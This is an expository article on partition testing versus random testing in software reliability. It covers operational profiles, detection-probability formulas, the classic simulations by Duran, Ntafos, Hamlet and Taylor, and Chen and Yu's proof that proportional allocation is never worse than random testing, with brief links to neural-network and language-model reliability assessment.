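# Partition testing, random testing and verified cells in neural-network reliability assessment

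## What are partition testing and random testing, and what is each for?

Partition testing and random testing are two ways of choosing which inputs to test a computer program on. In partition testing, the tester divides the program's possible inputs into groups by some rule, then tries at least one input from every group. In random testing, the tester draws inputs by chance from the whole collection, without grouping them. Testers need such methods because, as Musa and Ackerman (1989) point out in *Quantifying Software Validation*, any nontrivial program has vastly more distinct inputs than a tester could ever run. Software engineers have disagreed since the late 1970s about how to choose which inputs to test.

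### Terms and notation

The input domain, D, is the set of all inputs a program can receive. A partition divides D into non-overlapping subdomains D_1, …, D_k that together cover D. In this literature, an input is whatever the program needs for one complete run from a fresh start. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) treat the whole sequence of commands given to an interactive program, which can be long, as a single input. They also assume a perfect oracle, meaning that whoever or whatever judges the output notices every failure.

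Some inputs turn up in use far more often than others. The operational profile is the probability distribution that records this: it gives each input t a probability Q(t) of being the next one the program receives, and these probabilities sum to one. Adding up Q(t) over a subdomain D_i gives the subdomain's weight, p_i. The failure rate θ_i is the probability that an input drawn from D_i makes the program fail, and θ without a subscript is the same probability for the whole domain. Since every input lies in exactly one subdomain,

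θ = p_1θ_1 + p_2θ_2 + … + p_kθ_k = Σ p_i θ_i.

Take an invented payroll program that handles three kinds of request.

| Subdomain | Weight p_i | Failure rate θ_i | p_i θ_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monthly pay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Staff who joined mid-month | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.0009 |
| Back-dated corrections | 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.0020 |
| Whole program | 1.00 | | θ = 0.0038 |

The program fails on 38 requests in 10,000, so its probability of failure per request, θ, is 0.0038. Corrections are 1% of the workload but cause more than half of the failures. Reliability is the probability of completing N runs without a failure, which is (1 − θ)^N if the runs are independent. For 100 requests, it is about 68%.

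If a second firm buys the same program and sends it the three kinds of request in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, the failure rate rises to 0.0236 and the chance of 100 runs without a failure drops to about 9%. The code is the same, but reliability also depends on how a program is used, so a reliability figure is hard to interpret without the pattern of use it is based on.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use operational profiles to weight a model's results on different kinds of task. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites two scores from their evaluation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble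 the first set nine times in ten would get roughly 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%. These mixes are made up for illustration, as were the profiles in the evaluation, and a large part of the difficulty is finding out what users really ask.

### Why testers partition

Partition testing lets testers use what they know about a program to divide its inputs into subdomains. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) allow this knowledge to come from almost any source, including the specification, the code, the project's history, and even a programmer's private worries about a particular routine. One subdomain might contain all the inputs that use a certain feature, and another might contain all the inputs that make the program follow a certain path through its code.

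Partition testers hope the program treats all the inputs in a subdomain alike. Hamlet and Taylor call a subdomain homogeneous when the program succeeds on all its inputs or fails on all of them. If every subdomain is homogeneous, one test per subdomain can replace testing every input.

Real subdomains are seldom like this. Hamlet and Taylor use a standard example, a program that reads the lengths of a triangle's three sides and reports whether it is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. The specification suggests one subdomain for each answer. If the programmer compares the first side with the second and the second with the third, but forgets to compare the first with the third, the program gets 5, 5, 3 right but calls 5, 3, 5 scalene. Both triangles belong to the isosceles subdomain, so a tester who picks only the first will wrongly conclude that the program handles isosceles triangles correctly.

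The tester has to draw subdomain boundaries before knowing where the faults are. Splitting a subdomain to separate the good inputs from the bad is easy afterwards, but Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. Drawing finer boundaries in advance may help, but it gives no assurance, because, as Musa and Ackerman observe, a single bit among thousands may separate an input that runs correctly from one that does not. Testers don't usually know that every subdomain is homogeneous, since knowing this would take them most of the way to proving the program correct.

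So testers take several inputs from each subdomain and hope to find any that fail. They normally draw these inputs uniformly. Hamlet and Taylor argue that a tester with grounds for favouring some inputs should use those grounds to divide the subdomain further. Some current work does not require subdomains to be homogeneous. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, only groups requests of comparable difficulty. Each subdomain then has a failure rate somewhere between zero and one, which the assessor must estimate.

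Many popular methods called partition testing divide inputs into groups that can overlap, so the groups are not strictly partitions. In statement testing, for example, the tester tries to execute every statement in the program and groups inputs by the statements they execute, so an input that executes two statements belongs to two groups. Making each overlap a separate group produces a true partition, but the new groups may no longer correspond to anything a tester cares about. Overlapping groups are also much harder to analyze mathematically, and most of the classical results leave them out.

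### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

People test software either to find failures so that they can repair the program, which Frankl and colleagues call debug testing, or to estimate how often it will fail in use, which they call operational testing. In operational testing, people run the program on inputs drawn from the operational profile.

For the first purpose, the usual measure of a method is its detection probability, the probability that a set of tests reveals at least one failure. With n independent tests drawn from the whole domain, it is

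1 − (1 − θ)^n.

With n_i tests from each subdomain D_i, it is one minus the probability that all of them pass:

1 − (1 − θ_1)^{n_1} × (1 − θ_2)^{n_2} × … × (1 − θ_k)^{n_k}.

Three random requests to the payroll program, drawn from the first firm's mix of requests, have about a 1% chance of exposing a failure. One request from each subdomain has a 21% chance, because the tests always include a failure-prone correction. These failure rates favor partition testing, but others favor random testing. If ordinary monthly pay failed 1% of the time and the other two subdomains never failed, one test from each subdomain would detect a failure with probability 1%, and three random tests with probability 2.7%.

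A partition test can give a badly misleading estimate of the failure rate in use. Suppose a tester runs 100 requests from each of the three original subdomains. On average about 21 of the 300 will fail, or 7%, while the true failure rate in use is 0.38%. The tester can correct the estimate by computing a failure rate for each subdomain and combining the rates using the weights, but only if they know the weights. A tester who picked inputs because they were strange, and has no record of how likely each one was to be picked or to occur in use, cannot make this correction.

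Passed tests are no easier to interpret. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) asks the reader to imagine the programmer as an opponent who knows the debugging tests in advance. Such a programmer could make the program pass every test and still leave it wrong. Honest programmers produce a milder form of this problem when they repair the faults that tests expose. The tests then pass, but Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to think that tests aimed at corrected faults have any further significance.

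A small model from Frankl and colleagues makes the relation between the two purposes more exact. Suppose all of a program's failures come from one set of inputs, and a single repair would fix them all. Users hit this set with probability q per run, and debug tests hit it with probability d per test. After T tests, with the repair made if any test fails, the expected failure rate is q(1 − d)^T under debug testing and q(1 − q)^T under operational testing. Debug testing therefore gives a lower expected failure rate whenever d is greater than q, which should be the case if the tester has good hunches about which inputs fail. But because d depends on those hunches and q depends on the users, a long run of passes in debug testing may be good evidence that d is small and still reveal almost nothing about q.

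When a program has several sets of failing inputs, the testing method that finds more failures may leave the program less reliable than the other method would, because some failures hardly ever occur in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many of these helps users less than repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years. The paper is about self-driving cars, whose developers face the same choice between staging difficult scenarios and accumulating ordinary miles.

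Debug testing is still useful. When failures are already very rare, operational tests will almost never trigger one, and Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing then offers the only hope of further improvement. However, it cannot demonstrate that the improvement has taken place. Hamlet and Taylor similarly allow that a tester can build a partition to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so infrequent that nobody encounters one until it is too late.

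### Two meanings of "random"

Random testing means drawing inputs by chance. Some classical papers use the operational profile as the distribution, and others use the uniform distribution, under which every input in the domain is equally likely.

Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, treat all inputs as equally likely. If D contains d inputs, of which m cause failures, and subdomain D_i contains d_i inputs, of which m_i cause failures, then p_i = d_i/d, θ_i = m_i/d_i and θ = m/d. The formula θ = Σ p_i θ_i still holds, but θ is now the proportion of possible inputs that cause failures. In the payroll program, back-dated corrections might make up 95% of possible inputs, since they allow any date and any amount, but only 1% of actual requests. If the failure rates within the subdomains stay the same, the uniform θ is about 0.19, some fifty times the rate that the first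 firm experiences.

Chen and colleagues made this choice because they want to find faults, with no preference for one fault over another, and because the operational profile is often unknown, especially for a new product. The profile can also change over time or differ between customers. They quote the testing author Boris Beizer's complaint that when nobody can predict what users will do, sampling from a supposed profile "isn't even random testing, it's arbitrary testing."

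The uniform distribution is unsuitable, however, for estimating failures in use, as Hamlet showed with two examples. Genuine radar signals have a structure that nearly all possible signals lack, so a tester who draws signals uniformly is unlikely ever to select one that a radar could receive. Payroll files have regularities that random data lack. Live signals and historical files would be better test data. Hamlet also had doubts about the operational profile. A large program may consist mostly of special cases, written by different people in different circumstances, in which case good behaviour on the common cases is poor evidence about the rare ones. This seems right as a warning against generalising from one part of a program to another, but it does not refute the narrower claim that a sample from the profile estimates θ for that profile.

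### The dispute that started the research

Chen and colleagues trace the debate to two books. In 1978, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for the final testing of a program. A year later, Glenford Myers described it in *The Art of Software Testing* as "probably the poorest" method of designing test cases. O'Reilly's *Test-Case Design*, a chapter of the third edition of Myers's book, still describes random-input testing as "the least effective methodology of all", on the ground that a random selection has little chance of being close to the best possible set of tests.

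That is a weak argument for choosing partition testing over random testing, since a partition test may also be far from the best possible set. The two books also addressed slightly different questions. Myers defined testing as running a program "with the intent of finding errors", whereas final testing is largely about deciding whether the program is good enough to release. Still, they left a question that calculation could settle, and in 1984 Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos set out to compare the two methods with simulations and experiments.

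The question has since come back in work on neural networks. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides a network's input space into small cells, estimates how often the network misclassifies inputs from each cell, and adds up these estimates, weighted by how often each cell occurs in use. The sum is again Σ p_i θ_i. The partition testing paper it names as an inspiration is Hamlet and Taylor's, which concluded that partitioning does little to justify confidence in a program.

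## Did the first simulations show that partitioning finds more failures?

The first simulations, which Duran and Ntafos reported in 1984, showed a small advantage for partition testing, which a random tester could cancel by running about a quarter more tests. In 1990 Hamlet and Taylor looked for settings in which the advantage was large, but found them only after changing how often users reach the parts of the program that fail.

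Both pairs of researchers compared the detection probabilities given earlier, using the same total number of tests for both methods. The probability is 1 − (1 − θ)^n for n random tests and 1 − Π(1 − θ_i)^(n_i) for n_i tests in each subdomain D_i, where Π is the product over all subdomains. They had to invent the failure rates θ_i and the weights p_i, and the results depend heavily on these values.

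### The simulation of 1984

A common ideal at the time was path testing, in which the tester tries every path through the code. Each input follows exactly one path, so path testing is a form of partition testing. Duran and Ntafos (1984) could therefore study it in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* by simulating partitions in general.

In Duran and Ntafos's simulations, as Hamlet and Taylor describe them, each program had 25 or 50 subdomains, and the partition tester ran one test in each. Duran and Ntafos drew the subdomains' weights (the probabilities that a random input falls in each one) from a uniform distribution, so random inputs reached some subdomains far more often than others. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. These rates imitate nearly homogeneous subdomains, which should suit partition testing.

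If the failure rates are uniform within each range, the average failure rate of a subdomain is 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.0245, or about 0.044. With 25 subdomains, one test in each therefore detects a failure with an average probability of 1 − (1 − 0.044)^25, or about 67%. Twenty-five random tests do so slightly less than 60% of the time. When Hamlet and Taylor reran the simulation, one run gave 68% for partition testing and 58% for random testing. Duran and Ntafos found that 32 random tests matched the average effectiveness of the 25 partition tests.

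In this model, partition testing and random testing find the same number of failures on average (25 × 0.044, or about 1.1 per program), because weights and failure rates are unrelated. Partition testing spreads the failures more evenly across programs. Random testing more often finds two or three in one program and none in another. Detection probability is the chance of finding at least one failure in a program, so the extra failures don't raise it.

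The gap was also small because most of the simulated programs, about 60% (0.98^25), could be expected to have no failure-prone subdomain among their 25. In those programs, failures were spread thinly across all the subdomains, so it hardly mattered where the tests went.

Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective than partition testing, because nobody has to devise the subdomains. They also reported experiments with actual random testing, which they believed confirmed that it is a useful way to validate programs. In their survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), Zhu, Hall and May agreed that random testing may be more cost-effective, but said that partition testing reaches high confidence more easily.

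Whether 32 random tests take less work than 25 partition tests depends on whether a person or a machine checks the outputs. If a machine generates the inputs and checks the results, the seven extra tests add almost no work. If a person has to work out the right answer each time, they may take more work than drawing up the partition. Hamlet and Taylor thought that random testing on a much larger scale would be impractical without a mechanical oracle to check the outputs, and that most programs have none. Their exceptions include a program that replaces an older system, whose outputs can be compared with the new ones, and a coding and decoding scheme, where the final output should equal the input.

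### The limit for equally used subdomains

Hamlet and Taylor began with a simpler model, in which a random input is equally likely to fall into any of K subdomains and the partition tester runs one test in each. The two formulas give the same answer if all the subdomains have the same failure rate, and they differ most when one subdomain contains all the failures.

Since that subdomain has weight 1/K and the program as a whole fails at rate θ, the subdomain's own failure rate must be Kθ. The partition tester runs exactly one test there and detects a failure with probability Kθ. The random tester, with K tests, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^K. Random testing is therefore

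[1 − (1 − θ)^K] / (Kθ)

times as effective as partition testing. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so the best the partition tester can hope for is Kθ = 1, a subdomain in which every input fails. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure. Putting θ = 1/K into the formula gives 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K for random testing, and as K grows this falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. So even against a perfect partition, random testing remains 63% as effective. It misses the bad subdomain about 37% of the time, and about 26% of the time it wastes tests by hitting it twice or more.

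For less extreme cases the formula gives the following ratios.

| Number of subdomains, K | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | impossible (Kθ > 1) | 0.63 | 0.95 |

When Kθ is small, the ratio is roughly 1 − Kθ/2. For partition testing to gain even 10%, Kθ has to be about 0.2, so K has to be of the same order of magnitude as 1/θ. This is again because both methods encounter the same number of failures on average, here Kθ, and random testing does worse only when several failures turn up in one set of tests. If one failure is unlikely, two are much less likely. A program that fails once in 10,000 runs would need thousands of subdomains before partitioning made a noticeable difference, and one of them would have to contain a large share of the failures.

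This limit applies only when random inputs reach all the subdomains equally often. Few real partitions are like that.

### Varying the simulation

Hamlet and Taylor then returned to Duran and Ntafos's model, with its unequal weights, and changed its settings in turn. They raised the proportion of failure-prone subdomains from 1% to 30%, widened and narrowed the ranges of the high and low failure rates, and tried other numbers of subdomains and of tests in each. Partition testing was more effective in every case, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective. Making the subdomains more homogeneous helped partition testing a little. Random testing was 99% as effective with high rates above 0.80 and low rates below 0.20, and 85% as effective with high rates above 0.99 and low rates below 0.01.

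These percentages make random testing look somewhat better than it was. In the last case, the average probability of detecting a failure was 0.49 for partition testing and 0.34 for random testing. Dividing 0.34 by 0.49 gives 69%, but Hamlet and Taylor report 85%. They seem to have averaged the ratios for the individual simulated programs. Most of the programs had no failure-prone subdomain, and on those the two methods nearly tie, which raises the average. Still, the difference between 0.49 and 0.34 is not dramatic.

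According to Chen and colleagues, Loo and Tsai simulated a wider range of situations in 1988 and confirmed that random testing does better than partition testing under certain conditions, particularly early in testing.

Hamlet and Taylor criticized the model because its simulated programs failed far too often. When they reproduced Duran and Ntafos's case, the average failure rate was 0.04, or one run in 25. Even in the case with the widest gap between the methods, it was 0.017, and nobody would expect to release a program that failed that often. The model also could not represent a tester who chooses subdomains to catch failures, because a subdomain's failure rate was unrelated to how often users reached it.

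The second fault seems to me the more serious, in its effect on the comparison, than the first.

With 25 subdomains, the average weight is 4%, so a subdomain that fails on every input typically makes the whole program fail on 4% of its runs. Random testing finds such a fault quickly. The faults that testers design partitions to catch usually affect inputs that users rarely enter, and the model contained hardly any faults of that kind.

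### Failures in rarely used subdomains

To fix this, Hamlet and Taylor gave subdomains with higher failure rates lower weights. As they strengthened this link between failure rate and weight, the ratio they printed fell from 0.90 to 0.77, with average detection probabilities of 0.71 for partition testing and 0.48 for random testing. At the strongest setting the ratio rose to 0.83, which is probably noise. The formula for partition testing does not include the weights, so its detection probability should have stayed the same at every setting, but the printed values range from 0.64 to 0.71.

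They also simulated programs with "hidden" subdomains, which random inputs hardly ever reach, and found much larger differences between the methods. One set of their figures fits a program that fails once in 100,000 runs and has 25 subdomains, 20 of them hidden. Twenty-five random tests detect a failure in it with probability 0.00025. If inputs from the hidden subdomains fail 1% of the time, one test in each of those 20 subdomains detects a failure with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, which is about 700 times the probability for random testing. But if the hidden subdomains never fail, only five of the 25 partition tests can detect a failure, and the probability falls to 0.00005, a fifth of that for random testing. The two methods do equally well when the hidden subdomains fail as often as the program as a whole.

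Hamlet and Taylor ran a further experiment with 24 hidden subdomains and one exposed subdomain. They held the overall failure rate constant and gave each hidden subdomain a small chance that all its inputs would fail. Partition testing was clearly better when that chance was 1% or more and the overall failure rate was low, but random testing was significantly better when the chance was 0.1%.

Even when the failure rate is low, either method can therefore have a very large advantage, depending on whether the rare subdomains are the ones that fail. The model with equal weights might wrongly suggest that the two methods are then equivalent. Frankl and colleagues, among them Hamlet, later called random testing "a surprisingly good competitor for partition testing", though seldom better. They accepted that one can construct cases in which partition testing is much better at exposing failures,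 but nobody knew how often such cases occur in practice. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, went further and argued that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect.

### Does homogeneity matter?

Duran and Ntafos had treated homogeneity as the important property of a good partition. Hamlet and Taylor expected to see its effect in their simulations but did not, so they ran an experiment to look for it. They let the failure rates of the bad hidden subdomains vary between 0.9 and 1 in one version and between 0.2 and 1 in the other. The lower homogeneity of the second version made partition testing at most 22% less effective, and made no difference when no more than one subdomain in a thousand was bad. They did not consider perfect homogeneity, because establishing it would come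 close to proving the program correct.

Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing's advantage comes only from sampling more heavily where failures are likely. A few subdomains with failure rates far above the program's average help more than many nearly homogeneous ones with ordinary rates. In the payroll program, for example, the subdomain of back-dated corrections is far from homogeneous, with a 20% failure rate, yet it accounts for nearly all of the 21% chance that three partition tests will expose a failure. Repairing every fault in the ordinary monthly pay subdomain would make it perfectly homogeneous but change that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

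The contrast between the two properties is slightly overstated, because a subdomain where nearly every input fails is both failure-prone and nearly homogeneous. The experiments count against the value of homogeneity only in subdomains where most inputs work. Weyuker and Jeng's 1991 mathematical analysis led to a similar explanation, that a good partition groups failing inputs together.

If this is right, many popular methods have the wrong goal. A tester who divides the inputs by feature, or crosses one division with another to get finer groups, seeks coverage and homogeneity without asking where the program is likely to fail. Hamlet and Taylor's theory predicts that such partitions are the least valuable for exposing failures, although practitioners trust them most. Hamlet and Taylor still wanted testers to use systematic coverage, which helps them devise tests and notice when the programmer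 has left something out.

### Suspicion testing

The method they proposed instead, "suspicion testing", directs extra tests at routines that someone has reason to distrust. The least experienced programmer on the project may have written the routine, for example, or it may have failed before, needed substantial changes after an inspection, or come out of a design change made when most of the coding was complete. A designer's or coder's unease is also reason enough. The tester still exercises every routine, but might run 5N random tests on a suspect one if N would be enough to take every branch.

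The case for suspicion testing was theoretical, and Hamlet and Taylor said that empirical studies were needed to validate the theory. Its effectiveness depends on the quality of the suspicions. A tester who suspects the wrong routines is in the same position as the one who spends 20 of 25 tests on hidden subdomains that never fail.

Later work gives some support to the idea that testers should look for information about where failures lie. In *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2015) show that a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failing regions, but not their location, still needs at least half as many tests as random testing to find the first failure. For example, if a single failing region occupies 1% of the input domain, random testing needs 100 tests on average to hit it. A tester who knows the region's exact shape can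 at best lay out a grid of 100 points, one of which must fall inside the region, and try them in turn. This takes about 50 tests on average.

In experiments, adaptive random testing, which spreads random tests evenly over the input domain, needs only about half as many tests as ordinary random testing, so better spreading can gain little more. Knowing where the failures are could reduce the number further. Testers cannot know this exactly before testing, but Chen, Kuo and colleagues think that even a rough idea of which parts of the domain are more likely to fail is worth using, as Hamlet and Taylor had recommended.

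## When is partition testing guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing?

Partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if each subdomain's share of the tests equals its weight. Chen and Yu proved this in *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (1994), and later proved that no other allocation guarantees it regardless of where the failures are. The guarantee is useful when the tester doesn't know which subdomains are likely to fail, but the gain over random testing is usually small. The guarantee covers only the chance of finding a failure, not the program's reliability after repair.

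### How badly partition testing can do

The early simulations depended on invented failure rates. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked directly with the detection formulas, using the same total number of tests for both methods. They found that partition testing can be better than random testing, equally good, or worse, depending on where the failing inputs lie and how many tests each subdomain gets.

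Partition testing can do much worse than random testing. Suppose a tester divides a program's inputs into ten subdomains, one of which contains nearly all the inputs, and runs one test in each. If the program fails on one in 1,000 inputs in the large subdomain and on none in the others, the partition tests have a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, because nine of the ten tests cannot fail. Ten random tests would nearly all fall in the large subdomain and have about a 1% chance of finding a failure.

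Weyuker and Jeng identified several conditions under which partition testing never does worse than random testing. Chen and colleagues point out that most of these conditions are of little practical use because they involve failure rates that testers rarely know in advance. The exception is the condition that all subdomains are the same size and receive the same number of tests. Partition testing then does at least as well as random testing, and the two methods do equally well if every subdomain contains the same number of failing inputs. Hamlet and Taylor's model with equally used subdomains meets this condition, so partition testing could not have done worse than random testing in that model.

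### Proportional allocation and its proof

Chen and Yu removed the requirement that subdomains be equal in size, which few real partitions meet. Under their rule, a subdomain with weight p_i gets n_i = np_i of the n tests, so a subdomain with 30% of the inputs gets 30% of the tests.

The proof uses the standard fact that the geometric mean of nonnegative numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, and that the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. The arithmetic mean of n numbers is their sum divided by n, and the geometric mean is the nth root of their product.

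For each of the n partition tests, write down the probability that it passes. The list contains n_1 copies of 1 − θ_1, n_2 copies of 1 − θ_2, and so on. Multiplying the whole list together gives the probability that every test passes, so the inequality between the means gives

(1 − θ_1)^{n_1} × … × (1 − θ_k)^{n_k} ≤ [1 − (n_1θ_1 + … + n_kθ_k)/n]^n.

With proportional allocation, n_i/n = p_i, so the fraction on the right is Σ p_iθ_i = θ. The right-hand side becomes (1 − θ)^n, the probability that n random tests all pass. Partition testing is therefore no more likely than random testing to miss every failure. The two probabilities are equal only if all the subdomains have the same failure rate.

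Chen and Yu stated the result in terms of subdomain sizes because they drew inputs uniformly. The proof uses only the weights, so it also works for an operational profile, provided the tester follows the profile when choosing inputs within each subdomain.

The inequality also implies that partition testing has at least as high a detection probability as random testing whenever it produces at least as many failures on average. The average number of failures is n_1θ_1 + … + n_kθ_k for partition testing and nθ for random testing. Proportional allocation makes these averages equal, so its whole advantage comes from spreading the same average number of failures more evenly.

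### Why no other allocation is always safe

Any allocation that is not proportional gives some subdomain i fewer tests than its proportional share, so n_i < np_i. Suppose all of a program's failures lie in that subdomain, and inputs there fail at a very low rate ε. Partition testing finds a failure with probability about n_iε, while random testing finds one with a higher probability, about np_iε. So for every non-proportional allocation, there is some faulty program in which random testing is more likely to find a failure.

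Chen and colleagues call a strategy "universally safe" if it does at least as well as random testing for every program, wherever the failures lie. They report a 2000 proof by Chen and Yu that a strategy is universally safe if and only if its allocation is proportional. Requiring safety for only one particular program gives the tester hardly any more freedom. If the program has d possible inputs, of which m fail, and d is greater than (k − 1)[m(n − 1) − 1], a safe allocation can differ from the proportional one only by rounding each n_i up or down. With two subdomains, ten tests and 100 failing inputs, this applies to any program with at least 900 possible inputs.

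A small example shows what a tester gives up by choosing proportional allocation for its safety. A program has two subdomains, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the tester can run ten tests. An even split puts five tests in each subdomain, while proportional allocation puts nine in the common subdomain and one in the rare one. The table gives the detection probabilities for three programs, each with an overall failure rate of 0.09.

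| Failure rates (common, rare) | Random testing | Even split | Proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| (0.09, 0.09) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| (0, 0.9) | 0.61 | above 0.9999 | 0.90 |

When all the failures are in the common subdomain, the even split spends half its tests where there are no failures, so it is much less likely than random testing to find one. Proportional allocation's probability of finding one is only 0.002 higher than random testing's. When all the failures are in the rare subdomain, the even split is almost certain to find one. Proportional allocation still does far better than random testing, but it finds none of the failures one time in ten.

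Proportional allocation protects against doing worse than random testing, but a tester with good information may not want it. Chen and Yu showed that the guarantee also holds if subdomains with higher failure rates get more tests relative to their size. Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000), in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, call these "follow-the-crowd" strategies. The even split is one of them if the rare subdomain has the higher failure rate. The tester only needs to rank the subdomains by failure rate, without knowing the rates themselves.

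Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, suggest ranking subdomains by the complexity of the functions they exercise, or by how often earlier versions of the program failed there. They prove that moving tests from a subdomain with a lower failure rate to one with a higher rate never reduces the detection probability. Applying this repeatedly would put every test in the subdomain with the highest failure rate. Chan and colleagues advise against that because such tests could never reveal a fault whose failing inputs are all in other subdomains, and because testers usually want to exercise every function.

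### When the proportions do not come out whole

Proportional allocation often gives a subdomain a fractional number of tests. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a program has 100 possible inputs, 64 in one subdomain and 36 in the other, and the tester has ten tests. The exact shares are 6.4 and 3.6, so the tester must round to either six and four or seven and three.

Chen and Yu devised a rule for such cases, the Basic Maximin Algorithm. "Maximin" means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The tester first gives every subdomain one test. Each further test goes to the subdomain with the lowest sampling rate (tests divided by size). In the example, the rates after the first two tests are 1/64 and 1/36, so the third test goes to the larger subdomain. Its rate rises to 2/64, which is above 1/36, so the fourth test goes to the smaller one. After ten tests, the larger subdomain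 has received six and the smaller four.

Suppose the program has a single failing input at an unknown location. The average number of times the tests hit it equals the sampling rate of its subdomain. The lower of the two rates is 6/64, or 0.094, with six and four tests, and 3/36, or 0.083, with seven and three. Random testing gives 0.1 wherever the failing input lies, so the rule brings the worst case as close to random testing as whole numbers allow.

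Chen and colleagues report that the algorithm's allocation of tests is provably maximin, meaning that it gives the highest worst-case average number of failures, if there are few enough failing inputs. Nobody had an exact solution for the detection probability, but the two measures nearly agree when failure rates are low. A tester can also stop early or continue past the planned number of tests, because the allocation is maximin at every step after the first round.

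Rounding loses the strict guarantee, but the loss is small. The exact share of 6.4 lies between six and seven, so whatever the failure rates are, at least one of the two roundings produces at least as many failures on average as random testing, and so is at least as likely to detect a failure. The tester doesn't know which one, but a tester who suspects that the larger subdomain has the higher failure rate should choose seven and three, despite the maximin rule. In simulations that Chen and colleagues describe, six rounding methods each produced 40,000 near-proportional allocations, and about 99% of the allocations did better than random testing when averaged over 100 patterns of failures.

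The rule works less well when there are many tiny subdomains, because its first round assigns one test to every subdomain, regardless of size. With ten tests and ten subdomains, it produces the allocation that was ten times worse than random testing in the earlier example.

### How much testers gain in practice

A tester can apply proportional allocation again within each subdomain by splitting it and dividing its tests among the parts in proportion to their sizes. By the same proof, this cannot lower the detection probability. The splitting ends with n subdomains of equal size, each with one test.

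For a program that takes one number between 0 and 1,000, partition testing could use ten tests, one drawn at random from each range of 100. If the program fails on every number below 50, which is 5% of inputs, half of the first range fails. The ten tests then find a failure with probability 0.50, compared with 0.40 for ten tests drawn at random from all inputs. If the failing 5% is instead scattered evenly, every range has the same failure rate and partition testing has no advantage.

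The gain therefore depends on failing inputs lying close together. Chen and colleagues report an experiment on published programs with deliberately inserted errors. On average, one test per equal-sized subdomain had a detection probability about 7.5% higher than random testing. The largest improvement was 27%, and the smallest was not statistically significant. Hamlet and Taylor's limit for equally used subdomains implies that the improvement can never exceed about 58% on any program, because random testing is always at least 63% as effective.

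Whether such a gain is worthwhile depends on how easily the tester can make the subdomains. Cutting a numerical range into equal parts takes almost no effort, and Chen and colleagues recommend doing so instead of purely random testing. Dividing the valid payroll files into equal-sized groups would be much harder.

These comparisons allow the same input to be chosen twice, which a real tester would avoid. The difference is negligible for most programs. Leung and colleagues proved that tests without repeats are at least as effective as tests with them, even after adjusting for the number of distinct inputs tried. In the simulations that Chen and colleagues cite, the adjusted formula gave at least 99.9% of the true detection probability for domains of 153 or more inputs.

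Recent work extends the guarantee to programs whose outputs nobody can check individually. In metamorphic testing, the tester instead checks a relation between several outputs. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same value for an angle and for that angle plus 360 degrees. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) treats each group of related inputs as one test, which fails if the outputs break the relation. It proves that proportional allocation then never does worse than random selection, however the tester partitions the domain.

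In one example, Zhou and colleagues use a relation that requires five runs of a sine program, two on chosen angles and three on angles calculated from them. Thirty runs therefore allow six groups, with 12 chosen angles in total. If three subdomains have sizes in the ratio 1:1:2, they get three, three and six of those angles. Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on eight programs and 184 mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate errors. The results agreed with the theory, and the method generally did better than adaptive random testing.

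### Ntafos's objections

Simeon Ntafos, who had helped run the 1984 simulations, doubted that the guarantee was worth pursuing. His *On Random and Partition Testing* (1998) criticized proportional allocation as infeasible and costly, and Chen and colleagues replied to the criticisms. The debate continued in 2001 with his *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, which contrasted the early studies with the newer ones on proportional allocation.

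Ntafos objected that exact proportions can require a huge number of tests. The payroll program, with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, needs at least 100, and a program with a subdomain that users reach once in a million requests would need a million. Chen and colleagues answered that they had never told anyone to add tests to make the proportions exact, and that a tester should round instead.

A more serious objection is that random testing already produces a proportional allocation on average, so enforcing one makes partition testing, supposedly the stronger method, behave much like random testing. In the payroll program, 100 tests detect a failure with probability 33.2% under proportional allocation and 31.7% under random testing. A nearly even split of 33, 33 and 34 tests, with the 34 going to back-dated corrections, would detect one with probability above 99.9%.

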